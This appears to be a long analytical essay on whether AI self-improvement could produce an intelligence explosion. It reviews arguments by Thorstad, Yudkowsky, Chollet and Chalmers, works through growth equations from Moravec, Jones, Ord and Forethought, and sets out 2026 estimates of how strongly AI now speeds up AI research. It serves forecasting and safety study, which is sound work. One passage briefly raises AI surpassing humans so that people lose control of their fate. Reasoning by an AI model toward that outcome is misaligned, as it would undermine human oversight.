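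Economists also disagree about how general the decline is. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) found that American firms now produce more patents for each unit of research, and that firms with faster patent growth still tend to have faster productivity growth. The decline is in the productivity growth that remains after accounting for patents. Asterisk suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell. Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, since a firm can patent a small idea as well as a large one, and these results do not overturn the finding about chips. But they make it risky to assume that research productivity must also decline in AI.

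### Bottlenecks and physical limits

An algorithm can run no faster than its slowest part allows. If nine-tenths of the work becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the whole runs only ten times as fast. Thorstad uses this example to argue that a process of self-improvement would need every major part to speed up at once. He writes in one place that a single bottleneck is enough to slow growth, and in another that it is enough to halt an explosion. The example supports only the first claim, since a laboratory that worked ten times as fast would still do ten years' work in one.

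Yudkowsky's own guess was higher. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), he imagined AI researchers whose brains ran a thousand times faster but who still had to wait for their experiments, and thought they might make progress 50 times as fast. By the arithmetic of Thorstad's example, this means about 2% of the work could not be sped up, compared with Thorstad's 10%, though neither figure was measured. Yudkowsky also expects intelligent agents to look for ways around a bottleneck, which is why the world economy did not stop growing when some resource ran short in the Middle Ages.

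Physical limits could stop growth. Thorstad observes that the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, that packing them more tightly risks overheating the circuit, and that new chip factories cost billions of dollars. He infers that any route to better AI will eventually meet such obstacles. He is almost certainly right, but they could arise just above the human level or far above it. MIRI argues that the existence of a limit is little reassurance, just as it is little reassurance that a supernova isn't infinitely hot.

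Limits on transistors affect only one way of improving AI. Yudkowsky expects an AI to start with better algorithms and rented computers, because anything that requires a new chip factory would take too long. It is uncertain how far it could get that way, and Thorstad suspects that some algorithms may already be close to the best possible.

### A weaker hypothesis

Several of these arguments concern sustained growth in intelligence, which Thorstad's version of the hypothesis requires. Under *Summary*, a reader asked why the growth had to last, when a few days might be enough. Thorstad answered that a short burst would resemble the growth of world population from 1800 to 2000, which was impressive but hardly a break in history. The reader replied that the break comes when people are no longer the most intelligent beings and no longer control their own fate, however long the growth continues.

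In *Rebooting the singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson distinguish weak and strong versions of the singularity hypothesis. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety as the strong one, and that the objections to it are much less compelling. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, the abstract of a talk on the same criticisms, similarly argues that the most extreme take-offs are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could still change AI enough within a short time to matter for safety.

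Thorstad partly supports this reply when he concedes that falling research productivity may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". He argues that even a mild decline compounds over many cycles. His argument is therefore much stronger against the prospect of machines as far beyond us as we are beyond mice than against that of machines merely better than the best human researchers.

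Kirk-Giannini and Davidson also defend the strong version, using a model in which doubling the computing power has the same effect as doubling the number of AI researchers. One forum reader objected that human researchers each bring their own ideas and training, while copies of an AI are identical. Kirk-Giannini replied that the copies could retrain and develop new ideas, and that a company hiring more people has to choose from a pool whose best candidates it has already taken. The reader granted that the first few copies might each contribute fully, but expected later ones to add less, because a company staffed entirely by copies of one engineer would have all her blind spots.

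### What human evolution suggests

Chalmers offered one piece of evidence for the proportionality thesis. He thought the gap in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet made the difference between "a computer and nothing of importance". Thorstad replies that this example comes from a single moment, the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. The example also confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. It is also unclear whether Turing's machines could design anything. These objections succeed, so the Turing example gives the thesis very little support.

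Yudkowsky has better evidence. He asks what return a mind gets from using its thinking to improve its thinking, and introduces the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 more, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because a few of the neutrons emerged late. Without that delay, the same multiplication would have doubled the reaction every tenth of a second. The speed of growth can therefore depend as much on the length of each cycle as on the return.

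If the return on thinking is below the critical level, progress fizzles out, and millions of copies of von Neumann achieve little more than one would. If it is slightly above, AI gradually speeds up the world economy. Yudkowsky expects the return to be well above the critical level and the cycles to be short, and he cites human evolution as evidence.

Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and he attributes most of the difference in ability to better organisation. Evolution thus produced a species that could reach the Moon without needing a hundredfold increase in brain size or longer and longer periods of time. In his example, 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from *Homo sapiens*. If each step had been ten times as hard as the one before, the second interval should have been much longer than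 the first. He admits that these markers are arbitrary but thinks the fossil record of brain size also shows steady or slightly accelerating growth.

The brain's energy use supports the same conclusion. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, so if extra thinking had stopped being worthwhile, a better-organised brain could have shrunk and done the same work with less energy, but our ancestors' brains grew.

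Stronger selection for intelligence might have masked diminishing returns. Yudkowsky replies that mutations with small benefits rarely spread. A mutation that gives a 3% reproductive advantage has only about a 6% chance of spreading through a whole population, and in a population of half a million this takes about 875 generations. If later improvements had brought far smaller advantages, most would have disappeared.

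A more serious objection is that much of what separates people from chimpanzees may come from language and writing, which let millions of people pool their knowledge over centuries. A species can make that transition only once. If so, we would have no reason to expect a machine with a better brain to gain a comparable lead over us. Yudkowsky answers that people may have gained only a small part of what communication offers, since they cannot copy a skill from one brain to another as AI systems might. This is plausible, but he concedes that records of past growth can hardly settle the question.

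The evolutionary argument is also about something slightly different from Chalmers's thesis. Natural selection improved the brain but did not become a better designer as brains improved. The fossil record is therefore evidence about how hard minds are to improve, and Yudkowsky has to add that a designer who keeps getting smarter will improve them faster, which is some version of the proportionality thesis. The evidence also covers only the change from apes to humans, so Thorstad's objection to the Turing example applies here too. Improvement might become much harder above human intelligence.

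### Chollet and the environment

Chollet argues that no single brain can design an intelligence greater than itself. More broadly, he doubts an explosion because he thinks intelligence belongs to a whole system of brain, body, tools and culture. Children who grow up in the wild do not learn to speak, and a gifted person born 10,000 years ago had few ways to use that gift. Chollet argues that a better brain is of little use unless its surroundings improve with it, just as a factory cannot raise its output only by speeding up the conveyor belt.

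He also appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replies for MIRI that the theorem gives equal weight to worlds without patterns, where past events are no guide to future ones. Our world has patterns, so a thousand heads in a row are a very good guide to the next coin toss, and a mind that learns from experience has an advantage almost everywhere.

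Chollet also argues that if our brains were what limited us, people with exceptional IQs would have exceptional power over the world, and they don't. But human brains all share nearly the same design, so the differences between them are weak evidence of what a different design could do. Even von Neumann's brain was not a hundred times larger than other people's or ten thousand times faster. Someone who had studied only the cleverest chimpanzees could have used Chollet's reasoning to conclude, wrongly, that no primate would ever build a rocket.

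Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that started from scratch and surpassed all human players after three days of playing against itself. People had needed generations of teachers and recorded games to reach their level. Go is an unusually easy case, though, because a computer can simulate the program's entire environment, so it can play and score huge numbers of games. A new medicine, by contrast, has to be tested in patients. AI research falls between the two, since its experiments run on computers but the large ones are slow and expensive.

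Chollet is probably right that a mind without data, tools or experiments would soon stop improving, and Yudkowsky does not deny this. Yudkowsky's point is that Chollet has not shown how much experience a mind needs, which could be three days or thirty years.

### What "twice as intelligent" could mean

Thorstad's remaining argument is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a 2022 survey by Thompson and colleagues that covered chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved roughly linearly. If intelligence behaves like this, exponential growth in computing power cannot make it explode. Intelligence would grow exponentially only if computing power grew faster than exponentially.

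But the steps are equal only on particular scales. In chess's Elo rating system, every 400 points of difference multiplies the odds by ten, so a player with a 400-point lead should score ten points for each one the opponent scores, and a player with an 800-point lead should score a hundred. The same games can therefore show a program improving linearly in rating and exponentially in its odds against a fixed opponent.

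*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports that the computer scientist Toby Walsh uses such differences of scale to argue against the singularity. These differences also weaken the evidence for diminishing returns. Bloom and colleagues test whether each unit of research yields a constant percentage improvement, and Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asks why that should be the benchmark. The largest chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If an idea meant a fixed number of extra transistors, each researcher would now be producing about 1.8 million times as many ideas, even though there are 18 times as many researchers. The percentage is the better measure for judging whether exponential growth can continue, but its usefulness for that purpose is not evidence about ideas themselves.

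Tests with a maximum score can also mislead, because gains can shrink near the top of the scale even when models improve steadily. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) cites MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, as evidence of diminishing returns, because yearly gains fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose. But a model that starts at 60% and halves its errors every year gains 20 points, then 10, then 5. The shrinking MMLU gains are therefore consistent with either a slowdown or steady improvement.

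Thorstad is right to demand an explanation from anyone who thinks intelligence rises in proportion to hardware. That would make computers 33 million times as intelligent as they were in 1972, and it is hard to say what that could mean. But his own claim that intelligence has risen *less* than in proportion to hardware also requires a scale for measuring intelligence, and he does not have one either.

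It may be better not to measure intelligence at all. The reader of *Summary* who defended accelerating growth suggested looking instead at what it costs to get as much work out of AI as a human researcher does in a year. The choice of intelligence scale doesn't affect that cost, or the time between one specified result and the next. Suppose that an automated laboratory takes twelve months to halve the computing power needed to train a model of a given standard, eight months to halve it again, and five months to halve it a third time. Its progress is speeding up, and this is true however the model's intelligence is measured. Counting in halvings is still a choice of scale, but it is based on a quantity that affects what the laboratory pays for computing.

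## When self-improvement fades, accelerates or runs to infinity in the models

A laboratory that halves its training costs in twelve months, then again in eight, then again in five is speeding up. Whether it keeps speeding up depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. Computer scientists and economists have modeled this kind of feedback with equations since the 1980s. The equations show what would have to be true of AI research for progress to fade, accelerate or run to infinity, but they cannot predict what AI will do.

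### One exponent, three kinds of growth

The simplest model is

dA/dt = kA^p

A is the level of AI, and dA/dt is the rate at which it rises. The constant k sets the overall pace, and the exponent p sets the strength of the feedback. Doubling A multiplies the rate by 2^p. If p is 1, the rate also doubles, so every doubling of A takes the same amount of time. If p is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, and if p is above 1, each takes less time.

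Suppose k is 1 and A starts at 1. One unit of time is then the time A would take to double at its starting pace.

| Feedback | A at time 1 | A at time 1.9 | A at time 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | 2.25 | 3.8 | 36 |
| p = 1 | 2.7 | 6.7 | about 22,000 |
| p = 1.5 | 4 | 400 | none (infinite at time 2) |

Better AI speeds up progress in all three rows, so all three are cases of recursive self-improvement. Even in the first row, A rises six times as fast at time 10 as at the start. But A is by then 36 times as large, so its percentage growth rate has fallen to a sixth of its initial value. The fixed-rate savings account follows the same equation with p = 1, and the rising-rate account with p = 2.

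Raising k tenfold makes everything happen ten times sooner without changing the kind of growth. A laboratory could therefore become much faster without its feedback becoming any stronger.

Exponents above 1 can come from assumptions that look harmless. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, by the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999), models computers producing the knowledge that makes computers more powerful. If total computing power is proportional to knowledge, knowledge grows exponentially. But if both the power of each computer and the number of computers are proportional to knowledge, total computing power rises with the square of knowledge. The model then reaches infinity in a finite time, although Moravec had expected growth in this range to be tame.

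*SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) later gave a formula for the date. With k = 1 and A starting at 1, A reaches infinity at time 1/(p − 1), which is 2 if p is 1.5, 10 if p is 1.1, and 100 if p is 1.01. The date gets later as p approaches 1, but it is finite for every p above 1.

Close to the threshold, as with the savings accounts, one cannot tell the eventual outcome from early progress. At time 10, A is about 13,800 if p is 0.99, about 22,000 if p is 1, and about 37,600 if p is 1.01, although A eventually reaches infinity only in the last case. Someone who cared only about the period up to time 10 would not need to tell the three cases apart.

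### Jones's equation with AI as the workforce

The exponent p combines several features of research. Many recent models separate them using an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in general.

Researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate, so Jones's equation uses L^λ, where L is the number of researchers and λ (lambda) is at most 1. If λ is 1, progress is proportional to the number of researchers. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast.

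Ideas may also get harder to find. The equation represents this with a factor A^(1−β). If β (beta) is 0, a fixed team improves the technology by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the team adds the same amount each year, so its percentage gain halves whenever A doubles. The whole equation is

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

where δ (delta) is a constant for the productivity of researchers. A fixed team has p = 1 − β, so its progress is slower than exponential whenever β is above 0. Exponential progress then requires a growing workforce, as it did in the chip industry.

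Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. If A measures how efficiently AI uses those computers, doubling A lets the laboratory run twice as many AI researchers. L is then proportional to A, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = k × A^(1+λ−β)

Ord (2026) gives this derivation in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. In it, automation raises p by λ, from 1 − β to 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 only if λ is greater than β.

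AGI does not settle whether that condition holds. If an AGI can do all the research, the research workforce grows as AI improves instead of staying the same size. But λ depends on how well research can be divided among many workers, and β on how quickly good ideas run out. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.8, full automation raises p from 0.2 to 0.7, and progress still fades. If λ is still 0.5 but β is 0.3, full automation raises p from 0.7 to 1.2, and progress accelerates. An AGI that cannot do AI research, or costs too much to use for it, may leave p unchanged.

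Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the condition with AGIs that write research papers. One AGI writes one paper a month. After two papers, efficiency doubles, so the same hardware can run two AGIs. If each doubling requires three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 3 months and 4.5 months. If each doubling requires only 1.5 times as many, they take 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1 month, and infinitely many doublings fit into eight months.

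Forethought distinguishes the two cases with a quantity r, the number of times AI software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, which is equivalent to the earlier condition that λ is greater than β. For A to keep growing by a steady percentage, L^λ has to rise in step with A^β, so each doubling of research goes with λ/β doublings of A, and r equals λ/β.

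Ord and Forethought use r for different quantities, though both have their threshold at 1. Ord's r is the exponent called p here. In the papers' example, the case that reaches infinity has an r of about 1.7 in Forethought's sense and about 1.4 in Ord's.

| λ | β | p (Ord's r) | Forethought's r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 71% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 2 | 84% |
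| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 141% |

In the first two rows, r is the same by Forethought's definition, but progress accelerates at different rates. Ord's r better indicates how sharply progress speeds up, while Forethought's is easier to estimate from past research.

Progress that fades can still be fast for a while. If Forethought's r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so AI software would become about 30 times better in ten months.

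Researchers also need computers for experiments. To account for this, Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, add a third quantity to Jones's equation, α (alpha), the share of research input that comes from thinking instead of experiments. If the laboratory buys no more chips, only the thinking grows as AI improves, so the exponent becomes 1 + αλ − β. Suppose that λ is 1 and β is 0.7. The exponent is then 1.3 if thinking is the only input (α = 1) and 0.8 if thinking and experiments matter equally (α = 0.5). Progress accelerates only in the first case, even though AI does all the research in both.

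Even this version may overestimate self-improvement, because it assumes that more thinking can always make up for some of the missing experiments. If more thinking can't, adding AI researchers will help less and less.

Davidson and Houlden also assume that software has a ceiling. They lower r by a fixed amount at each doubling, so that it reaches zero at the ceiling. If the ceiling is 20 doublings away (about a millionfold improvement) and r starts at 2, progress accelerates for the first ten doublings, during which software improves about a thousandfold. If r starts at 1.25, progress accelerates for only four doublings, a sixteenfold improvement. An r slightly above 1 would therefore not be enough for a long explosion. They admit that r might fall faster or more slowly.

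Models without such a ceiling usually treat λ and β as constants, which is a guess about research that nobody has yet done. Forethought points out that the costs of transistors and solar panels fell by a steady percentage with each doubling of total production, sometimes for decades. But making more of a product is not the same as doing research on it, and Forethought concedes that a wrong formula could overturn its analysis.

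### Faster than exponential but always finite

In the equation with a fixed exponent, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a definite date. Ord shows that with other equations, growth can be faster than every exponential and still be finite at every date.

Moravec had found an example in 2003:

dA/dt = A × (1 + log A)

Here log is the natural logarithm. Starting from 1, A reaches about 5.6 at time 1, about 600 at time 2 and about 190 million at time 3. At time 10 it has more than 9,500 digits, but it never becomes infinite.

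Whether infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time depends on how quickly they shorten. If p is 1.5, each doubling takes 71% as long as the one before, so the total time is finite, just as 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 2. In Moravec's example, the hundredth doubling takes about a hundredth of a time unit and the thousandth about a thousandth. These times add up roughly like 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + …, which grows very slowly but eventually passes any number, so infinitely many doublings take forever.

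Ord states the general rule for any equation in which the rate of progress depends only on A, written dA/dt = f(A). The time that A needs to climb a small step is the size of the step divided by f(A). A reaches infinity at a finite date only if all these times, from the starting level upwards, have a finite total:

∫ dA / f(A) < ∞

The borderline is very fine. If the factor (1 + log A) in Moravec's example is squared, A reaches infinity at time 1.

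This intermediate kind of growth could occur if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the number of AI researchers grew. Ord suggests that each researcher's contribution might be proportional to the logarithm of the total number. But he accepts that duplicated effort or harder ideas could easily cancel this small gain, so the possibility would be of little practical importance if feedback were instantaneous.

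Data showing accelerating growth can wrongly suggest that a singularity is coming. Suppose some measure of AI grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the next, and so on. After a year it has risen about 310-fold and is growing by 120% a month. Anyone who assumed a fixed exponent would conclude that the measure would become infinite within a finite time, but if the pattern continued, it never would.

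### Generation time

The equations so far assume that every improvement immediately helps to produce the next. In practice, a laboratory has to design, train and test a new model before the model can do any research. Ord calls the time one such cycle takes the generation time, and thinks earlier work has neglected it.

The level of AI can become infinite by a finite date only if infinitely many generations come before that date. If every generation takes a year, only ten fit into ten years, and the level stays finite even if each generation squares it. The level also stays finite if generations get shorter but never shorter than an hour.

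Ord turns this into a theorem. In a model with separate generations, A reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if, two conditions hold:

1. All the generation times together add up to a finite total.
2. A grows without limit as the generations go by.

Meeting one condition by a wide margin does not make up for failing the other. Suppose that the *n*th generation takes 1/*n* years and multiplies A by 2^A. A then grows extremely fast, but the generation times add up to infinity, so A stays finite at every date. Now suppose that the *n*th generation takes 1/*n*^1.01 years and adds only 1/*n* to A. Infinitely many generations fit into about 101 years, and the total added to A grows without limit, so A reaches infinity. As long as the improvements do not shrink too quickly, whether A reaches infinity in finite time depends on how fast the generations shorten.

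A model based on the work of the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff shows how generations might shorten. In it, AI researchers take over the work of making computers faster, and they run on those same computers. When computers double in speed, the researchers think twice as fast and need half as long for the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, as in Chalmers's illustration of a strict singularity. If this pattern continues forever, infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

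That is Ord's simplified version. The original equations, in Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), also include the money needed to buy the machines. The cost of computing halves every four years while the research community stays at its original size, and halves faster as artificial researchers join it. If the first year's spending could buy a machine equal to the whole human community of computer scientists, the model reaches infinity after about 4.5 years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21.5. Solomonoff wrote that infinities usually show that the equations have broken down, and he did not expect a literal one. He predicted only that the community's capacity would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

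Setting a minimum generation time in the simplified model changes its outcome completely. Suppose no doubling can take less than one month. The first five still take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. The sixth would have taken about three weeks, but now it takes a month, as does every later one.

| Doublings completed | Rise in computing speed | Month reached with no minimum | Month reached with a one-month minimum |
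|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2-fold | 24 | 24 |
| 5 | 32-fold | 46.5 | 46.5 |
| 6 | 64-fold | 47.25 | 47.5 |
| 10 | about 1,000-fold | 47.95 | 51.5 |
| 17 | about 131,000-fold | just before 48 | 58.5 |

At month 48, when the original model reaches infinity, computers in the limited version are only 64 times as fast as at the start. From then on their speed grows exponentially, doubling every month and so multiplying by 4,096 each year. Without any feedback, computers would be about five times as fast by month 58.5.

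Ord thinks an intelligence explosion might follow a similar path. Progress would start as an exponential at the pace of human researchers. It would then speed up as AI shortened the generations, settle into a much steeper exponential once they could get no shorter, and level off as AI approached some ceiling.

The minimum length of a generation depends on the kind of improvement. In Ord's examples, a new way of printing chips takes decades, a better way of training models takes months, and rewriting the software around a model takes seconds. The fastest loops are not necessarily the most powerful, because a model that keeps rewriting the software around it will probably run out of improvements if the model itself stays the same.

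Long training runs need not stop progress from accelerating, as Forethought shows. If algorithms become 30 times as efficient, a laboratory could use a threefold gain to cut a two-month training run to 20 days, and the remaining tenfold gain to train a larger model. If it repeated this, training times could fall towards zero, though Ord is surely right that some minimum exists. Even a one-month minimum, however, allows growth fast enough to give little comfort to anyone worried about an explosion.

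Delay also limits how fast feedback can build up. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, borrows the reproduction number from epidemiology and uses it to measure how much further improvement a small improvement leads to. If this number is 2 and developing a successor takes six months, the effect of the first improvement can at most double every six months. Hiring more people or buying more computers raises that limit only if it shortens the six months.

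In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), the economist Phil Trammell points to a related weakness in the standard models. With a fixed λ, enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. If λ is 0.5, a million times as many researchers make progress a thousand times as fast, and a trillion times as many make it a million times as fast. Trammell finds this implausible. However many engineers join a robot factory today, they cannot double its productivity in the next ten minutes, because they have to try changes and see the results before making further ones. At any time, a project can usefully employ only so many researchers.

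Better tools for dividing and coordinating work can raise that limit. If they improve as fast as the AI workforce grows, the standard result still holds. If they improve more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology, an explosion still happens, but later. If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation can raise the growth rate but not keep it rising indefinitely. Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, but he argues that past returns to research cannot establish this by themselves, because no past laboratory has had to coordinate millions of researchers added at once.

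### Adding up the feedback loops

Cunningham and colleagues replace the fixed exponent with a condition that can cover many kinds of feedback. They use elasticities, which measure how strongly one quantity responds to another. If a 1% rise in capability speeds up research by 0.5%, the elasticity is 0.5.

In their basic model of AI research, A is the efficiency of the algorithms, C is the capability of the AI systems, and Ȧ is another way of writing dA/dt. Better algorithms affect further progress by two routes. They make the next improvement easier or harder to find, and they make AI more capable, which helps it to find the next improvement. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the elasticities along each route and then add up the routes. Progress in algorithms accelerates without any growth in human labour or computing power if

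ε(A→Ȧ) + ε(A→C) × ε(C→Ȧ) > 1

Growth is faster than exponential only if a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the rate of further improvement by more than 1% in total. If the total is exactly 1%, growth is exponential, and if it is less, progress fades.

Suppose that a 1% improvement in algorithms speeds up progress by 0.4% directly and raises capability by 0.8%, and that each 1% of capability speeds up research by 0.9%. The total is 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.12, which is above 1, so progress accelerates. If a shortage of computers for experiments reduces the 0.9% to 0.6%, the total falls to 0.88 and progress fades.

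This total is the same quantity as the exponent p. In Jones's equation with AI as the workforce, the direct route contributes 1 − β and the route through AI contributes λ. But Cunningham and colleagues let the elasticities change as AI improves, so p can start above 1 and later fall below 1.

A total above 1 makes acceleration self-sustaining but doesn't guarantee that progress becomes infinite. In Moravec's example, the total starts at 2 and falls to about 1.09 when A reaches 22,000. It keeps approaching 1 but never reaches it, so progress accelerates for ever and stays finite. Cunningham and colleagues are therefore right to define acceleration and an intelligence explosion separately.

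Neither AGI nor full automation is part of the condition. An AGI might greatly increase the response of research to capability if thinking is the bottleneck, but only slightly if experiments are. A laboratory with no human researchers could therefore still have a total below 1.

Acceleration may not require full automation either. Burtsev's reproduction number compares how much AI's gains speed up research with how much harder further progress becomes. With constant feedback and no delay, it is the same ratio as Forethought's r. The number can pass 1 while people still do a large part of the work, if they test and adopt AI's contributions efficiently. Burtsev concludes that this threshold need not match any particular level of capability, and that progress may cross it before anyone notices an acceleration.

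Laboratories might cross the threshold together even if none could alone. Suppose each improvement at either of two laboratories leads to 0.7 further improvements there and, because ideas spread, 0.5 at the other. Each laboratory by itself is below the threshold of one, but together they produce 1.2 further improvements for every one they make.

These conditions hold computing power fixed. If AI also earns the money to pay for more research, growth is explosive when the technological and economic feedback together overcome diminishing returns, as Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*

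### What the models measure

Many of these models describe the efficiency of AI more directly than its intelligence. In Forethought's example, the AGIs never become better researchers, but the same computers run more of them. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the variable A is the efficiency of algorithms, and they note that it could accelerate while capability did not, for instance if capability had a ceiling.

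This choice avoids having to put intelligence on a scale, but it means a model can reach infinity without containing a superintelligence. Ord calls the result an "efficiency explosion" or, more precisely, a "labour explosion". He also doubts that current methods would succeed at tasks whose answers a computer cannot check, even with unlimited computing power.

If someone did model intelligence directly, Ord shows that the choice of scale would matter less for some questions than for others. The measure that grows by 10%, 20% and 30% in successive months grows faster than any exponential, but its logarithm grows only about as fast as the square of time. The choice between these two scales therefore affects whether progress is faster than exponential, but not whether it reaches infinity, because a quantity and its logarithm can only become infinite together. Hutter's chess scores are an exception,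 because one of his two scales has a maximum.

Ord regards models of efficiency as something like a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent whenever that was more useful. This is a reasonable lower bound on how much research AI could do, if the model is right about duplicated effort and diminishing returns, but it gives no lower bound on how intelligent the best system would become.

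## How strong the feedback from AI to AI research is so far

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated the quantities in their condition for self-sustaining acceleration. They concluded that the feedback was still too weak to keep speeding up AI progress by itself, but was getting stronger.

They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the index, gives a rule of thumb that a five-point increase corresponds to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon.

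### The 15% threshold

The calculation multiplies three quantities, one of which is the return to research. This is the rate at which algorithms improve divided by the rate at which research effort grows, and Forethought's r is the same ratio. The computing power needed to train a model to a given standard has fallen by about two-thirds each year, so algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year. The laboratories have also roughly tripled their staff and chips each year, so the return is about 1.

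Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling the efficiency of algorithms raises capability as much as doubling the computing power used for training. Across past models, each doubling of computing power has been associated with a gain of about 4.5 ECI points.

The last quantity is the effect of capability on research. There is almost no direct evidence of its size, so Cunningham and colleagues calculated how large it would have to be for acceleration to sustain itself. With a return of 1, doubling the efficiency of algorithms would have to more than double research effort. Doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points of capability, so each point would have to increase research effort by roughly 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to it had made its research at least 15% more productive.

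One estimate of the actual gain starts from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies from that time do not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and by the spring of 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded.

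The 9% gain per point is an average, but the condition depends on the most recent points. If productivity rose 1.5-fold over the first 11 points and then from 1.5-fold to fourfold over the last five, the average would still be 9%, but the gain would have been about 4% per point at first and about 22% per point by the end, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, but nobody has measured how fast.

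The threshold is uncertain too. One estimate they cite, which includes improvements at every stage of development, has algorithms becoming ten times as efficient each year. If research effort still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and a gain of 9% would exceed it. But research effort may also have grown faster than they assumed, which would mean a lower return and a higher threshold. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power spent on running coding models had risen a hundredfold in six months.

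Two of the economists who did the calculation called it "very loose" in a note for METR (2026) and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calculation is more useful for showing which measurements matter than for deciding whether the threshold is near.

### Why Naam's estimate is more pessimistic

On these figures, the feedback would have to be about 1.8 times as strong to sustain itself. Naam, who had earlier compared Intel to a self-improving superintelligence, estimated in September 2026 that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger.

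The two estimates are closer than they look, because Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate. They used it to show that even a generous figure falls short. They also note that research needs computers as well as people, so a gain in people's productivity raises total research effort by less. Researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, according to one study they cite. The table shows how their result changes if the gain was twofold, or if labour counts for only a third of research effort.

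| Rise in researchers' productivity over 16 points | Weight of labour in research | Gain in research effort per point | Strength needed, compared with now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | All | 9% | 1.8 times |
| 2-fold | All | 4% | 3.6 times |
| 4-fold | One third | 3% | 5.3 times |
| 2-fold | One third | 1.5% | 11 times |

The last two rows roughly match Naam's range. Someone can therefore accept Cunningham and colleagues' equation and still reach a figure like Naam's by trusting the staff's reports less and giving more weight to computers.

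Naam's own evidence is mostly about how little AI can do unaided. OpenAI published data on how often its models completed its researchers' tasks without human help. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, they succeeded only 86% of the time. At that rate, they would complete ten such tasks in a row about 22% of the time. Yet on METR's benchmark, Claude Mythos Preview completed 80% of coding tasks that take people three hours. Naam concludes that real AI research is at least ten times harder than the benchmarks suggest, although he accepts the two sets of tasks are not directly comparable.

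This is good evidence that AI could not run a laboratory by itself in the summer of 2026. It is weaker evidence about how strong the feedback is, because a model that fails one short task in seven can still save a lot of time for a researcher who spots the failures quickly. Naam also cites an Anthropic chart in which AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of research tasks but completes none autonomously. By Burtsev's reasoning, the feedback could still be strong if people check and adopt the AI's work efficiently.

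### Writing code and speeding up research

Before Claude Code, Claude wrote a "low single-digit" percentage of Anthropic's code, according to Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself*. By May 2026 it wrote more than four-fifths. An increase in the share of code written by Claude does not necessarily speed up research by the same factor.

The amount of code is slightly better evidence. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

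In a note on the eightfold figure, METR (2026) found that if each line of code were as good and as concise as before, a researcher would accomplish more than twice as much in every economic model it tried. In one standard model, if coding takes up half of a researcher's time, output rises with the square root of the amount of code, so eight times as much code means about 2.8 times as much output. If each new line were worth only a quarter of an old one, the same model would give only about 1.4 times as much output.

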